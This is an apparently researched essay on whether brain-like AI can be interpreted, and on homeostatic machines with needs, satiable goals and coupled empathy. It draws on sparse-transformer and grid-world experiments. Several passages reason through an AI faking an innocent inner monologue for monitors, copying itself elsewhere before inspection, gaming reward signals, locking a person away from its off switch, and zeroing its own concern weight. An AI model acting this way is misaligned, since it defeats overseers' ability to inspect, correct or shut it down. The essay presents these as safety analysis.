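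The chip should have been easier to explain than a brain, because it has no randomness and the researchers could record or damage any part of it. But a whole game uses many of the chip's functions at once, which made the test harsh. Jonas and Kording think disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single calculation. AI researchers can arrange that kind of test quite easily.

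*Connectomes*, a 2026 review of brain wiring maps, makes the fair point that nobody could make meaningful progress in reverse-engineering a chip without its wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording agree that they needed the diagram for their simulation. But the engineers of any artificial network, brain-like or not, already have a perfect wiring diagram and still have to work out what the connections do.

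### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system inspired the 19-neuron driving controller, is a natural test of whether a small biological network is easy to understand. It has 302 neurons, and researchers have an almost complete map of their connections. Yet Sar, Patton and colleagues write in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) that the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behavior "remains unresolved."

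Researchers understand parts of the C. elegans nervous system. They can use the wiring to predict which neurons are critical for movement, and they know which neurons respond to a gentle touch. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulation that imitates the activity of neurons involved in choosing movements. But the paper notes that relatively little is known about how the neurons between the senses and the muscles make decisions together.

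Some of the difficulty in understanding the worm comes from missing measurements. The wiring map shows where the connections are, but researchers mostly lack direct evidence of whether a chemical connection excites or inhibits the next neuron. They often assume that 26 neurons are inhibitory and the rest are excitatory. *CeDNe* adds that researchers have lacked a good way to combine their data on the worm's genes, wiring and neural activity. AI engineers don't have these problems, because they can read the exact strength of every connection. The difficulty of understanding such a tiny nervous system is therefore weaker evidence against readable AI than it seems.

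The worm's neurons coordinate differently when it roams for food than when it stays in one place, although the wiring is the same. This difficulty would probably carry over to AI, where an inspector who learned what a neuron did in one situation might be wrong about what it did in another.

### Making long connections expensive

In most artificial networks, the neurons in a layer have no particular location. Swapping two of them, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training in *Seeing is Believing*. The method gives each neuron a position and penalizes long connections.

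The network is trained to reduce its prediction errors plus a penalty for each connection, equal to the connection's length multiplied by its strength. A connection of strength 0.5 adds 0.1 to the penalty if its length is 0.2, but 1.0 if its length is 2. The training program also swaps the positions of neurons when this shortens their connections. Neurons that work together tend to end up close to one another, and many other connections weaken almost to zero.

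Liu and colleagues judged the results mainly by looking at diagrams. When a network had to calculate two unrelated formulas, it split into two parts, one for each. This reduced performance only slightly on most tasks. Accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, though that means a third more mistakes. All the tasks were small enough to run on a laptop within two hours.

A diagram can also be misleading about how a network works, even when it shows clear modules. One network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Its diagram showed three modules, which Liu and colleagues compared to voters in a majority vote. But removing any one module reduced the accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. If the modules were voting, the remaining two should still produce the right answer when they agree, so it isn't clear that voting is the right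 explanation.

*The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) tests a stricter kind of modularity, in which separate groups of neurons can't exchange signals. The network sorted pictures of clothing with about the same accuracy as a densely connected version. Its diagram is much tidier, partly because the researchers set the connections between groups to zero. The separation makes it easier to see which part of the network does something, though not necessarily how.

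### Biology or sparsity

The method of Liu and colleagues combines a brain-like idea, penalizing longer connections more, with an ordinary one, penalizing strong connections regardless of length. Engineers had long used the ordinary penalty to make networks sparse, meaning that few connections matter. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, separated the two ideas by training networks with different combinations of the sparsity penalty, the extra penalty for length and the swaps.

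Nainani looked for the circuit, or small group of neurons, that each network used to detect circles in handwritten digits. An 8 contains closed circles and a 3 doesn't. Nainani showed each network a 3, then replaced one neuron's activity with the activity it had for an 8. If this moved the network's output toward its output for an 8, the neuron probably helped to detect circles. Another test used pairs of digits to find neurons that detect straight lines. The gap in the table measures how far the circuit's output was from the whole network's, so a smaller gap is better.

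| Training method | Gap, circles | Gap, lines | Connections left in circle circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 7.12 | 13.7% |
| Sparsity only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 4.5% |
| Sparsity and length | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.8% |
| Sparsity and swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 3.7% |
| All three | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.4% |

Sparsity alone produced 86% of the full method's improvement on circles and 99% on lines. The brain-like additions still made the circle circuit much smaller, but the swaps increased the memory needed for training by about half. These were small networks that recognized digits, and Nainani didn't test whether people understood the smaller circuits better.

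OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried sparsity on language models without the brain-like parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on computer code and set all but the strongest connections to zero after each training step. The sparsest models kept about 1 connection in 1,000.

Gao and colleagues gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as ending a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that began it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it well. The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. In one model, the circuit for quotation marks needed nine connections. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another registered which kind it was, and a later part of the model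 copied that information to the end of the text.

The researchers also checked that these circuits were responsible for the models' performance. A model could still do a task when they froze everything outside the circuit at its average activity, but did badly when they removed the circuit and left the rest.

Gao and colleagues' best evidence came from predicting a mistake. One model had to close a list with either one bracket or two, and the circuit appeared to choose by averaging the number of opening brackets over the text. Suppose it closes two brackets whenever the average is above 0.15. A list inside another list has two opening brackets, so if the text has 10 symbols, the average is 0.20 and the model correctly closes both. If the text has 20 symbols, the average falls to 0.10 and the model closes only one. The researchers predicted that long lists would cause the real model to make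 this mistake, and they did. Long lists also caused the mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

Monty, AXIOM and the driving controller still need this kind of test, because it shows that people can use an explanation to predict a failure. But the researchers closely examined only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The explanation of the bracket circuit also left out hundreds of its connections to the rest of the model.

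A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the remaining connections could be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

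It isn't clear that a model has to perform worse to be easier to interpret. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, covers studies of neurons that each respond to a single concept. One study found that having fewer of these neurons improved performance, while another found that more capable models tended to have more of them.

### What the Dragon Hatchling adds

Pathway's Dragon Hatchling is closer to a working brain-like language model than the networks of Liu and colleagues. Its neurons' activity is never negative, and typically only about 5% of them are active at once. It keeps its short-term memory in its connections, which strengthen according to the Hebbian rule as it reads. Kosowski and colleagues found that it performed about as well as models built like GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion learned numbers. At least at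 this scale, that is a much better trade-off than extreme sparsity offers.

The researchers looked for connections that strengthened when the model read about a particular concept. They found one that responded to currencies in both English and French. To check it, they generated 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention currencies. For a random pair with one sentence from each group, the connection would be stronger on the currency sentence about 95% of the time.

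This is good evidence that the connection carries information about currencies. But the researchers searched a great many connections for ones like this and named only a few. They also didn't run the same test on an ordinary language model, so the result doesn't show whether the brain-like design made such a connection easier to find. A better experiment would compare models with and without Hebbian memory that had equally sparse activity.

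Kosowski and colleagues also hope to predict what a large model will do without examining everything it has learned. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following individual molecules. If a model's behavior followed similar laws as it grew and ran for longer, short tests might show how likely it was to go wrong during a long task. A simple learning rule would then be useful for safety even if what the model had learned remained hard to interpret. But they describe guarantees about a model's long-term behavior as an ultimate goal, not something they have achieved. Also, a gas is predictable because no single molecule has much effect, whereas one unusual plan could greatly affect what a model does. And if the model had a harmful goal that the short tests didn't reveal, a guarantee that it would keep behaving as it had in those tests would do little to make it safe.

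### Byrnes's four objections

Byrnes has met several people who thought interpretability would make brain-like AGI safe. In the 2026 revision of his introduction to the subject, he supports interpretability research but gives four reasons not to rely on it. He thinks these reasons would apply even if a brain-like system were easier to interpret than a language model.

His first worry is that people may not be able to describe some of what a machine has learned. A charismatic salesperson uses thousands of small habits that she couldn't put into words. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models might also do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description." But an inspector may not need a full description. They suggest building sparse models of a narrow set of important behaviors, such as deception. That might be enough to catch a salesperson who planned to lie, but it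 would help less if she misled customers through the same habits that made her charming.

Some people hope that a brain-like machine would have an inner monologue that people could monitor. The monologue might summarize the machine's most important thoughts, and an inspector could read it much faster than the activity of individual neurons. But a lot of human thinking isn't verbal, and people can rehearse an innocent explanation while thinking about something else. A machine that knew someone was reading its monologue could learn to do this too.

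Byrnes also asks how anyone would examine millions of entries in a world model if each one took careful study. Gao and colleagues needed about a day per circuit. At that pace, one person working 250 days a year would need 4,000 years to study a million circuits. Other AI systems could do most of the work, and sparse circuits could make this easier by giving them simpler pieces to explain. But if the automated explanations were wrong for 1% of a million entries, 10,000 of them would be wrong, and people would have no easy way to tell which ones.

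A brain-like AGI would also keep learning, so an explanation of it could go out of date. Inspectors could save time by checking only what had changed since the last inspection. The Dragon Hatchling might suit this approach because its sparse activity changes relatively few connections at a time, and Monty might suit it because it keeps its models of different objects separate. But a small change can have large effects. When Liu and colleagues slightly altered a network's starting values, training produced a noticeably different arrangement of connections. An AGI might also be able to change its goals while changing very little else.

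Byrnes's last objection is that a company that kept pausing its machine for inspection would lose to a less careful competitor. Sparse models make this worse, since one that matched a $1 million ordinary model might cost at least $100 million to train. Gao and colleagues have begun work on a cheaper option, training a sparse model to imitate the internal activity of an ordinary one. In early tests, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had appeared in its input and transferred the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. Developers could then sell the ordinary model and study the sparse one, though training the sparse one would still be expensive.

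A company could also avoid the pauses by inspecting a copy while the original kept working. If each inspection took a day, the original would have a day to carry out a plan that nobody had read. That might be acceptable for a robot that sorts packages, but not for a machine that could copy itself to someone else's computers in an hour.

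## Machines that regulate an inner state

Hawkins hopes to keep machines safe by leaving out hunger, fear and the wish to survive. Some neuroscientists want to give machines needs of their own instead. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed this in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They point out that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. They argue that in an unpredictable world, an intelligent machine should have its own overriding goal of preserving itself, as living things do.

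### A body that can fail

A phone measures its battery and dims its screen when the charge is low, but nobody thinks it feels anything. Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mental expression of how well a body is doing. An animal that feels hungry or hurt has a reason to change its behavior. Man and Damasio think a machine that regulated itself in a similar way might gain a source of motivation and a new way to evaluate its own behavior.

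Man and Damasio look to soft robotics for the sensors the machine would need to monitor its own condition. Nerdist describes one of their examples, a rubbery electronic skin that contains droplets of liquid metal. When the skin tears, its electrical conductivity changes across the damaged area, so a robot could detect and locate the damage.

The body also has to be vulnerable. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) defines vulnerability as a loop in which a machine becomes less able to look after itself as its condition gets worse. For example, a robot with a low battery might move slowly and take longer to reach its charger. A number labeled "hunger" doesn't make a program vulnerable unless something stops working when the number gets too high.

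A signal from torn skin falls far short of pain, and Man and Damasio claim only that their machines would have "equivalents to feeling." Whether the machine feels anything may not matter much for safety, because its needs would affect its behavior either way, as any other reward function would.

### An agent with three needs

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, is trying to build an agent that actually feels. In an interview with PRISM (*Mark Solms*, 2025), he describes feeling as the way an organism registers that it is moving toward or away from the conditions it needs to survive. He thinks feeling is the most basic form of consciousness and that it comes from the upper brainstem, a region Byrnes assigns to the steering subsystem. Damage to two cubic millimeters there can cause a coma. Children born without a cortex still startle, giggle when tickled and howl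 when hurt. Solms admits that a skeptic could call these reflexes, so he also cites patients who had intense emotions when doctors stimulated the brainstem with electrodes.

In September 2025, Solms's agent existed only in software. It had three needs and moved around a grid to find resources that would meet them. The locations of these resources changed over four seasons, and the agent could climb a hill to work out which season it was in. Much like other active inference agents, it tried to reduce the errors in its predictions about how to stay within its limits. Solms's team was also building a virtual reality version so that people could try the same task and report how they felt.

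He insists that the agent must have several needs. Someone whose thirst and sleepiness are both 8 out of 10 can't treat them as a single need of 16 out of 20 and reduce it by sleeping, because she will die if she doesn't drink. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) describes a similar test environment, in which an agent that stays at the best place for one resource runs low on the others.

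Nobody can observe another being's feelings directly, so Solms wants researchers to agree in advance on a set of tests for them. His favorite is based on an experiment in which researchers put drugs such as cocaine or nicotine in one part of a zebrafish tank. The fish came to prefer that part, although the drugs don't nourish them and can harm them. Solms takes this as evidence that the fish were pursuing the feeling itself. He expects his agent to pass some of the core tests between 2028 and 2030, and says he will have made a mistake somewhere if it doesn't.

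Solms advises Conscium, a company that sells Verifyax, a service for testing AI agents. He also advises PRISM, the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines, which interviewed him and received seed funding from Conscium, according to *Digital minds in 2025*. Conscium's *Can We Make AIs Sentient*, an announcement of an online debate on November 3, 2026, still describes him as working to build agents that genuinely feel. He was to debate the psychologist Nick Humphrey, who thinks felt experience depends on the cortex and occurs only in social animals that need a developed sense of self. If Humphrey is right, an agent could look after itself perfectly in Solms's grid without feeling anything.

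Solms doesn't present his agent as a way to make AI safe. He told PRISM that its main benefit would be to explain consciousness, and that putting such a machine to work sounded to him like slavery. He sees little danger in the agent itself, which is less intelligent than a zebrafish, but he accepts that the same design could be dangerous in a much more intelligent machine. When he showed early work to bioethicists at his institute, they were terrified. Asked whether they had calmed down, he said his team had become "more careful about who we speak to," which could also mean that the team hears fewer objections. The university's ethics committees still oversee the project, and Solms wants the field to agree on rules for such research.

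### Reward as a fall in drive

Solms's agent and Man and Damasio's machines need some rule that turns a bodily condition into a reason to act. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer one for animals. They describe an animal's condition *H* as a list of quantities *h₁*, *h₂* and so on, such as blood sugar and body temperature. Each has a setpoint, *h₁\**, *h₂\** and so on. They use "drive" to mean a single number, the distance between the animal's condition and its setpoints:

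D(H) = ᵐ√( |h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + … )

The values of *n* and *m* control how steeply drive rises. If both are 2, drive is simply the straight-line distance between two points. When something changes the animal's condition by *K*, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose a robot has setpoints of 10 units each for battery charge and coolant, and has 6 units of charge and 9 of coolant.

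- At (6, 9), its drive is √(4² + 1²) = 4.12.
- It gains 3 units of charge and reaches (9, 9). Its drive is now √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, so the reward is 2.71.
- It gains another 3 units and reaches (12, 9). Its drive rises to √(2² + 1²) = 2.24, so the reward is −0.82.

The same 3 units were valuable when the robot needed them and harmful when it didn't, and their value also depends on the robot's other needs. If it had only 2 units of coolant instead of 9, the first 3 units of charge would lower its drive from 8.94 to 8.06, a reward of just 0.88. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to the way people don't play chess on an empty stomach. The formula combines all needs into one number, but it still prevents the mistake Solms describes. Once a person is fully rested, more sleep only increases her drive, and she has to drink to lower it.

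Keramati and Gutkin proved that a learner that maximizes this reward also minimizes its total deviation from the setpoints, provided it gives later rewards somewhat less weight than earlier ones. This rules out one kind of cheating, in which a robot at its setpoints drains its battery to earn reward by recharging it. The boat in Coast Runners could earn points forever by going in circles, but the robot would lose as much reward by draining its battery as it gained by recharging, and slightly more once it discounted the later gain.

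The proof assumes that the learner correctly estimates how each outcome will change its inner state. Animals judge food by its taste, long before they digest it, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that they like saccharine because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will nourish them. Suppose a faulty charger gives the robot every sign of receiving 3 units but delivers none. If the robot's reward depends on those signs, it gets a reward of 2.71, stays at (6, 9), and gets 2.71 again the next time. So a want that should be satiable becomes insatiable when a machine can get the signal without meeting the need. This resembles what the zebrafish did with cocaine, so Solms's best evidence of feeling would also be evidence of a flaw that safety researchers worry about.

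### Why satiable wants might be safer

A machine with a bounded goal, such as keeping its battery at 10 units, has no use for an eleventh, whereas a machine that maximizes the number of paperclips can always use more steel. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024), independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues that bounded goals lower the stakes and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions. Going too far is bad for the goal itself, as when someone overeats, so the machine doesn't need a separate rule against it. Pihlakas even counts laziness as desirable, because a lazy machine stops when it has finished its task and causes fewer side effects.

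*Research agenda for training aligned AIs* extends the idea beyond bodily needs. It proposes giving AI systems target ranges for goals such as happiness and novelty, and perhaps also safety and fairness, so that several systems could coexist without seeking unlimited power.

Setpoints can also make a machine cautious. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals preferred a guaranteed outcome to a gamble with the same average payoff. If drive grows as the square of the distance from a setpoint, missing the setpoint by 3 units for certain gives a drive of 9, while a coin toss between missing it by 0 and by 6 gives an average drive of 18. A machine with this reward would avoid plans that might turn out very badly for it, but not necessarily plans that would be bad for people.

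Giving a machine a goal that can be satisfied doesn't remove instrumental convergence. Russell's coffee robot had only the goal of fetching one cup of coffee, and it still had a reason to disable its off switch. A machine with a setpoint also has to stay there, so it can always try to make its supplies more secure. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of losing power, which would leave it 10 units from its setpoint, for an expected drive of 0.1. A backup generator that independently fails 1% of the time would reduce this to 0.001, and a second one would reduce it to 0.00001.

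If the effort of building a generator lowers the robot's reward by 0.05, it will build the first, which saves 0.099, and skip the second, which saves less than 0.001. A paperclip maximizer would gain as much from its tenth factory as from its first. Satiable goals therefore limit how many resources a machine has reason to gather, but only if its reward also includes a penalty for gathering them. Without that penalty, the robot always has a tiny reason to build another generator.

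A machine also has a job to do beyond meeting its own needs. A factory robot with a full battery still has to run the factory, and its owners may always want more output. Pihlakas suggests diminishing returns for goals like this, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and says needs that affect safety should outweigh these goals when the two conflict. That seems sensible, but someone then has to design the reward for the job as carefully as the reward for the needs.

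### A network that feeds on digits

In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man and Damasio, with Hartmut Neven of Google, tested a small part of the 2019 proposal. They trained a network that recognized handwritten digits and could also change its learning rate, the size of the adjustment it makes after each example. At regular intervals, for example every 100 images, the network could "ingest" the digit it had just seen or reject it. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered the rate, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 raised it. The network tested both possible learning rates on recently seen images and kept the one that gave better results. If it mistook a 9 for a 0, it would also mispredict the digit's effect on its learning rate.

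The researchers then made the labels unreliable by swapping pairs of them, so that, for example, every image of a 0 now counted as a "nine" and every image of a 9 as a "zero". With no swaps, the homeostatic network did slightly worse than one with a fixed learning rate. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, or about one every 100 images, the fixed-rate network fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic one kept improving.

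The result shows that a network can benefit from adjusting itself in a changing world, but it is weak evidence that vulnerability caused the benefit. The comparison networks had either a fixed learning rate or one that varied at random. The experiment included no network that could try two rates and choose the better one but didn't have to ingest digits, and the ability to choose might explain the gain by itself. Man and colleagues also didn't compare their network with standard methods for adjusting learning rates. The network had no setpoint to reach, so the experiment didn't test whether wants that can be satisfied make a machine safer. The researchers did ask what could go wrong with robots optimized for self-preservation, and suggested empathy as a remedy.

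Later designs keep the idea of an inner condition that affects learning. In *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025), a rise in a variable called stress makes an agent learn faster, so it can correct the mistake that caused the stress. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) replaces single setpoints with acceptable ranges for quantities such as energy, heat and strain on a robot's motors.

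### Do machines learn when to stop?

Pihlakas has tested satiable goals more directly, in small grid worlds where an agent looks for food and drink. In one, more food is always better. In another, the agent loses points if it has eaten too little or too much. A third adds the same rule for drink.

He trained standard reinforcement learning programs for about a million steps on each task and then tested them on new layouts. He also tested a language model, GPT-4o mini, and a simple program whose rules he wrote by hand. The table shows average scores. It includes the best of three versions of DQN, the learning program that did best when food was unlimited.

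| Task | Random moves | DQN | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, no limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food, with a target | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink, with targets | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

DQN and GPT-4o mini were almost perfect at getting as much food as possible, but did no better than random moves when they had to keep food within a range. A few handwritten rules were enough to get a positive score on this second task, so it wasn't too hard. Training and testing DQN on the same layout raised its best score there only to −72.91. The averages don't show whether the agents ate too much or too little. Both programs were basic, and Pihlakas tested GPT-4o mini only once on each task, so the results are weak evidence of what a better learner could do. But they do show that an agent given a satiable reward may not learn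 to follow it.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid and gave language models a simpler task. At each of 100 steps, the model read its current level of a resource and chose how much to consume, while the level also drifted at random. The model earned a point for each unit consumed. If the level was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance. The study ran each task ten times with GPT-4o mini and ten times with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

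Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to control. When they had two, they sometimes lost control of one, although the levels were independent and the model had access to its full reward history. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for the first few steps, then began consuming more and more of one resource. By step 99, it was consuming 325 units at a time, and the level was 10,984 units above its target of 100. At that step, the model gained 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 in penalties.

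The models also did badly at a task with diminishing returns, in which they divided 10 units between two goals at each step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon put everything into one goal and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Splitting the same units evenly would have earned about a third more, before counting the penalty for imbalance. Telling the models they needed to balance the goals reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

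Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have started to copy their own recent answers, or fallen back on a habit of maximizing. They published selected failures rather than overall failure rates, and both models were small, so current models may do much better. The models also only read about the rewards, whereas the agents Man, Damasio and Solms have in mind would have built-in needs. The experiments are therefore better evidence about giving a language model satiable goals through instructions than about building a machine with such goals built in.

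In another run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels under control for about 40 steps before one began to climb, so a 30-step test would have missed the problem. Pihlakas also saw DQN agents in the grid worlds that did well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%.

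## Whether feeling machines would care about people

A robot that looks after its own battery does not yet have a reason to look after anyone else. In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente, Man, Damasio and six colleagues propose giving it one. They argue that a safe machine must be vulnerable itself and must also share the feelings of others, and that otherwise it may behave like a sociopath.

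### Knowing that someone is in pain

Psychologists often divide empathy into working out what another person feels (cognitive empathy), sharing the feeling (affective empathy) and wanting to help. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that AI researchers have concentrated on machines that recognize emotions and display sympathy, and have overlooked affective empathy.

Suppose a shopping assistant can tell from a widower's voice that he is lonely. If its reward depends on sales, it can use his loneliness to decide when to offer him another subscription, and the better it reads him, the more it will sell. But if his distress also made the assistant worse off, it would have a reason to help him.

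*"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* (Nerantzi, 2025) examines how far the comparison between AIs and psychopaths holds. Nerantzi quotes Jack Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath who wrote that he knew many emotions only from words, reading and imagination. In some studies, psychopaths failed to distinguish between harming someone and breaking a convention, such as the rule against talking in class. Another study linked their high tolerance for pain to indifference to other people's pain. This link fits the idea that a machine has to be vulnerable before it can care, but it is only a correlation.

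The comparison also overlooks that a psychopath has selfish aims of his own, while the shopping assistant exploits the widower only because someone gave it a sales target. A lack of empathy is dangerous mainly when combined with a goal that makes other people useful or puts them in the way.

In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable quotes Damasio as saying that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself." Damasio has a US patent on the idea of giving AI a sense of vulnerability. In the version Crable describes, bad actions upset the machine's internal balance and good actions steady it. Someone would still have to specify which actions are good, and LeCun's guardrails have the same problem. Linking the machine's condition directly to a person's condition would avoid the need for a list of good actions.

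### Sharing a deficit

The link can be a small addition to the homeostatic reward described earlier, in which a machine earns reward when its drive falls. Let drive be the square of the distance from a setpoint, and add the partner's drive to the helper's, multiplied by a weight *w*:

D = D(helper) + w × D(partner)

Suppose the helper is 1 unit short of food and its partner is 4 units short. The helper considers giving away one unit.

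- Its own drive would rise from 1² = 1 to 2² = 4, a loss of 3.
- Its partner's drive would fall from 4² = 16 to 3² = 9, a gain of 7.

Sharing lowers the helper's total drive only if 7*w* is greater than 3, so the weight has to exceed 3/7, or about 0.43. With a weight of 0.5, sharing lowers the total from 9 to 8.5, so the helper shares the food. With a weight of 0.4, sharing would raise the total from 7.4 to 7.6, so it keeps the food. With a weight of zero, it would have no reason to share even if it knew exactly how hungry its partner was.

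Squaring makes the helper respond more to severe need. If the partner were 9 units short, one unit would lower its drive by 17, and any weight above 0.18 would be enough for the helper to give. The helper also stops fairly soon. After the first gift it is 2 units short and its partner 3, so a second gift would raise its own drive by 5 and lower its partner's by 5. A helper with a weight of 0.5 counts its partner's drive half as much as its own, so it would not give again.

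### Food sharing in simulation

Capuchin monkeys will pass food through a mesh to a neighbor that has none. Man and Naoto Yoshida based a set of simulations on this behavior in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. In the simplest simulation, two agents each have either high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, and then stays low until it eats. Only the helper can act, by eating or by passing food to its partner. The run ends if either agent spends ten steps in a row with low energy.

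Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of helper. The first responded only to its own energy. The second could also see its partner's energy. The third couldn't see its partner's energy, but its drive included its partner's drive with a weight of 0.5. The fourth could see its partner's energy and was affected by it.

Only the two helpers whose own drive included their partner's drive learned to share, and in those runs both agents stayed alive much longer. The helper that could see its partner's hunger but wasn't affected by it did no better than the one that neither saw it nor was affected by it. The helper that was affected by the hunger but couldn't see it passed food very often, apparently as a precaution. The helper that was affected and could also see the hunger passed food more selectively, when its partner was hungry.

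In two harder settings, the agents again helped each other only when one's condition affected the other's. In the first, the helper had to carry food along a row of five positions to a trapped partner. In the second, both agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought it food.

These results are clear, but helping demanded little of the helper. In the first simulation, passing food to a hungry partner gave the helper a 10% chance of going hungry. Under Yoshida and Man's formula for that simulation, a helper looking one step ahead would pass the food at any weight above about 0.1. In the row of five positions, a delivery took about ten steps and kept the partner going for 33 steps. Yoshida and Man tested only a weight of 0.5, so the experiments don't show how much concern a machine would need when helping demanded a lot.

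The helper also lost nothing when its partner starved and the run ended, because it earned reward only when its own drive fell. A self-interested machine that depended on people for repairs or electricity might help them without empathy, at least while it needed them.

### Whether the helper needs needs of its own

Christov-Moore and colleagues say that artificial vulnerability is necessary, but Yoshida and Man's simulations don't test this. Every helper had an energy level to maintain. They didn't include a helper that had no needs of its own and was concerned only with its partner. In the worked example, such a helper would hand over food at any weight above zero, because it would lose nothing.

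A later study, *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a test. Its agents, which had no bodies or needs, played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing.

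Each agent gave a weight λ to its partner's points and 1 − λ to its own. If it expected its partner to cooperate, cooperating was worth 3 and defecting was worth 5(1 − λ), so cooperating was better when λ was above 0.4. When both agents had a λ of 0.4, they cooperated with each other in 53% of rounds, compared with 99% when both had a λ of 0.7. When λ was zero, they never cooperated with each other, even if they had learned to predict their partner's moves.

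In both studies, the agents helped because their partner's outcome counted in their own reward. As the argument about sociopathic machines implies, prediction alone wasn't enough, but the agents didn't need to be vulnerable to help. Having needs might still help a machine understand harm, though it could also learn about harm from people, which some people would prefer. In the survey *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, one participant didn't expect robots to feel pain but wanted them to understand it.

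### A machine that protects itself

A machine with needs has a direct reason to resist being switched off. Man and colleagues suggested empathy as a remedy, and the same arithmetic shows how much it would help.

Suppose a machine's drive is the square of its distance from its setpoint, plus 0.5 times the same quantity for the person at its off switch. Being switched off would leave the machine 10 units from its setpoint and add 100 to its drive. It wouldn't injure her to prevent this, because that would put her 20 units from her own setpoint and add 0.5 × 400 = 200. But it would lock the door to keep her from the switch, which would put her only 2 units from her setpoint and add 0.5 × 4 = 2. Empathy of this kind could prevent violence and still leave people unable to turn the machine off.

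Defenders of feeling machines can fairly reply that Russell's coffee robot also resisted shutdown, although it had no needs. Needs add to a problem that any goal can create. Engineers could design the drive so that it counted as zero when the machine was off, but then a machine in distress would have a reason to switch itself off, perhaps while someone was relying on it. Threats of shutdown wouldn't help much, because they could encourage an AI to avoid detection, as Crable points out. That risk would be greater with a machine built to value its own survival.

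### Whether the concern would last

In both studies the researchers chose the weight and the agents couldn't change it, but a more capable machine might find a way to. In the worked example, sharing food lowers the helper's drive from 9 to 8.5, while setting its weight to zero would lower the drive to 1. The second option is far more rewarding but leaves the partner hungry.

Whether a machine would do this depends on how it judges its plans. If it tries to maximize its reward, it has a strong reason to stop caring. If it judges the future by what it cares about now, it will see that its partner would still be 4 units short and get no more help, so it will leave the weight alone. The tendency to protect a goal, which worried Russell, would then protect people, but it would also make the machine reluctant to let engineers correct a badly set weight.

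Learning could weaken a machine's concern for people more gradually, through the drift in learned scores that Byrnes describes. For example, a person who finds other people's suffering painful may learn to avoid the news. Yoshida and Man's simulated helpers couldn't look away, so the simulations didn't test whether they would learn to avoid seeing suffering.

A weight that never changes has a different drawback, which is that a partner could exploit the agent. Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent whose λ was fixed at 0.6 with a partner that always defected. The agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and still cooperated in at least 97% of rounds. In those rounds it earned nothing while its partner earned 5 points. Such an agent cooperates at a lower λ when it expects its partner to defect than when it expects cooperation. If the partner defects, cooperating gives the partner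 5 points, worth 5λ to the agent, while defecting is worth 1, so any λ above 0.2 is enough.

Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting the weight depend on how much the partner seems to care in return. That would protect the machine from swindlers, but it would also let the machine decide that someone no longer deserved its concern, and it might see people who want to switch it off as uncaring.

### Relieving distress without helping

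In the first simulations, the helper could directly read its partner's energy level. A real machine would have to use a person's face, voice or words to infer what she needs, and it might learn to change those signs instead of meeting the need. If Byrnes's imagined machine that keeps people on heroin judged them by their smiles, its drive would be very low.

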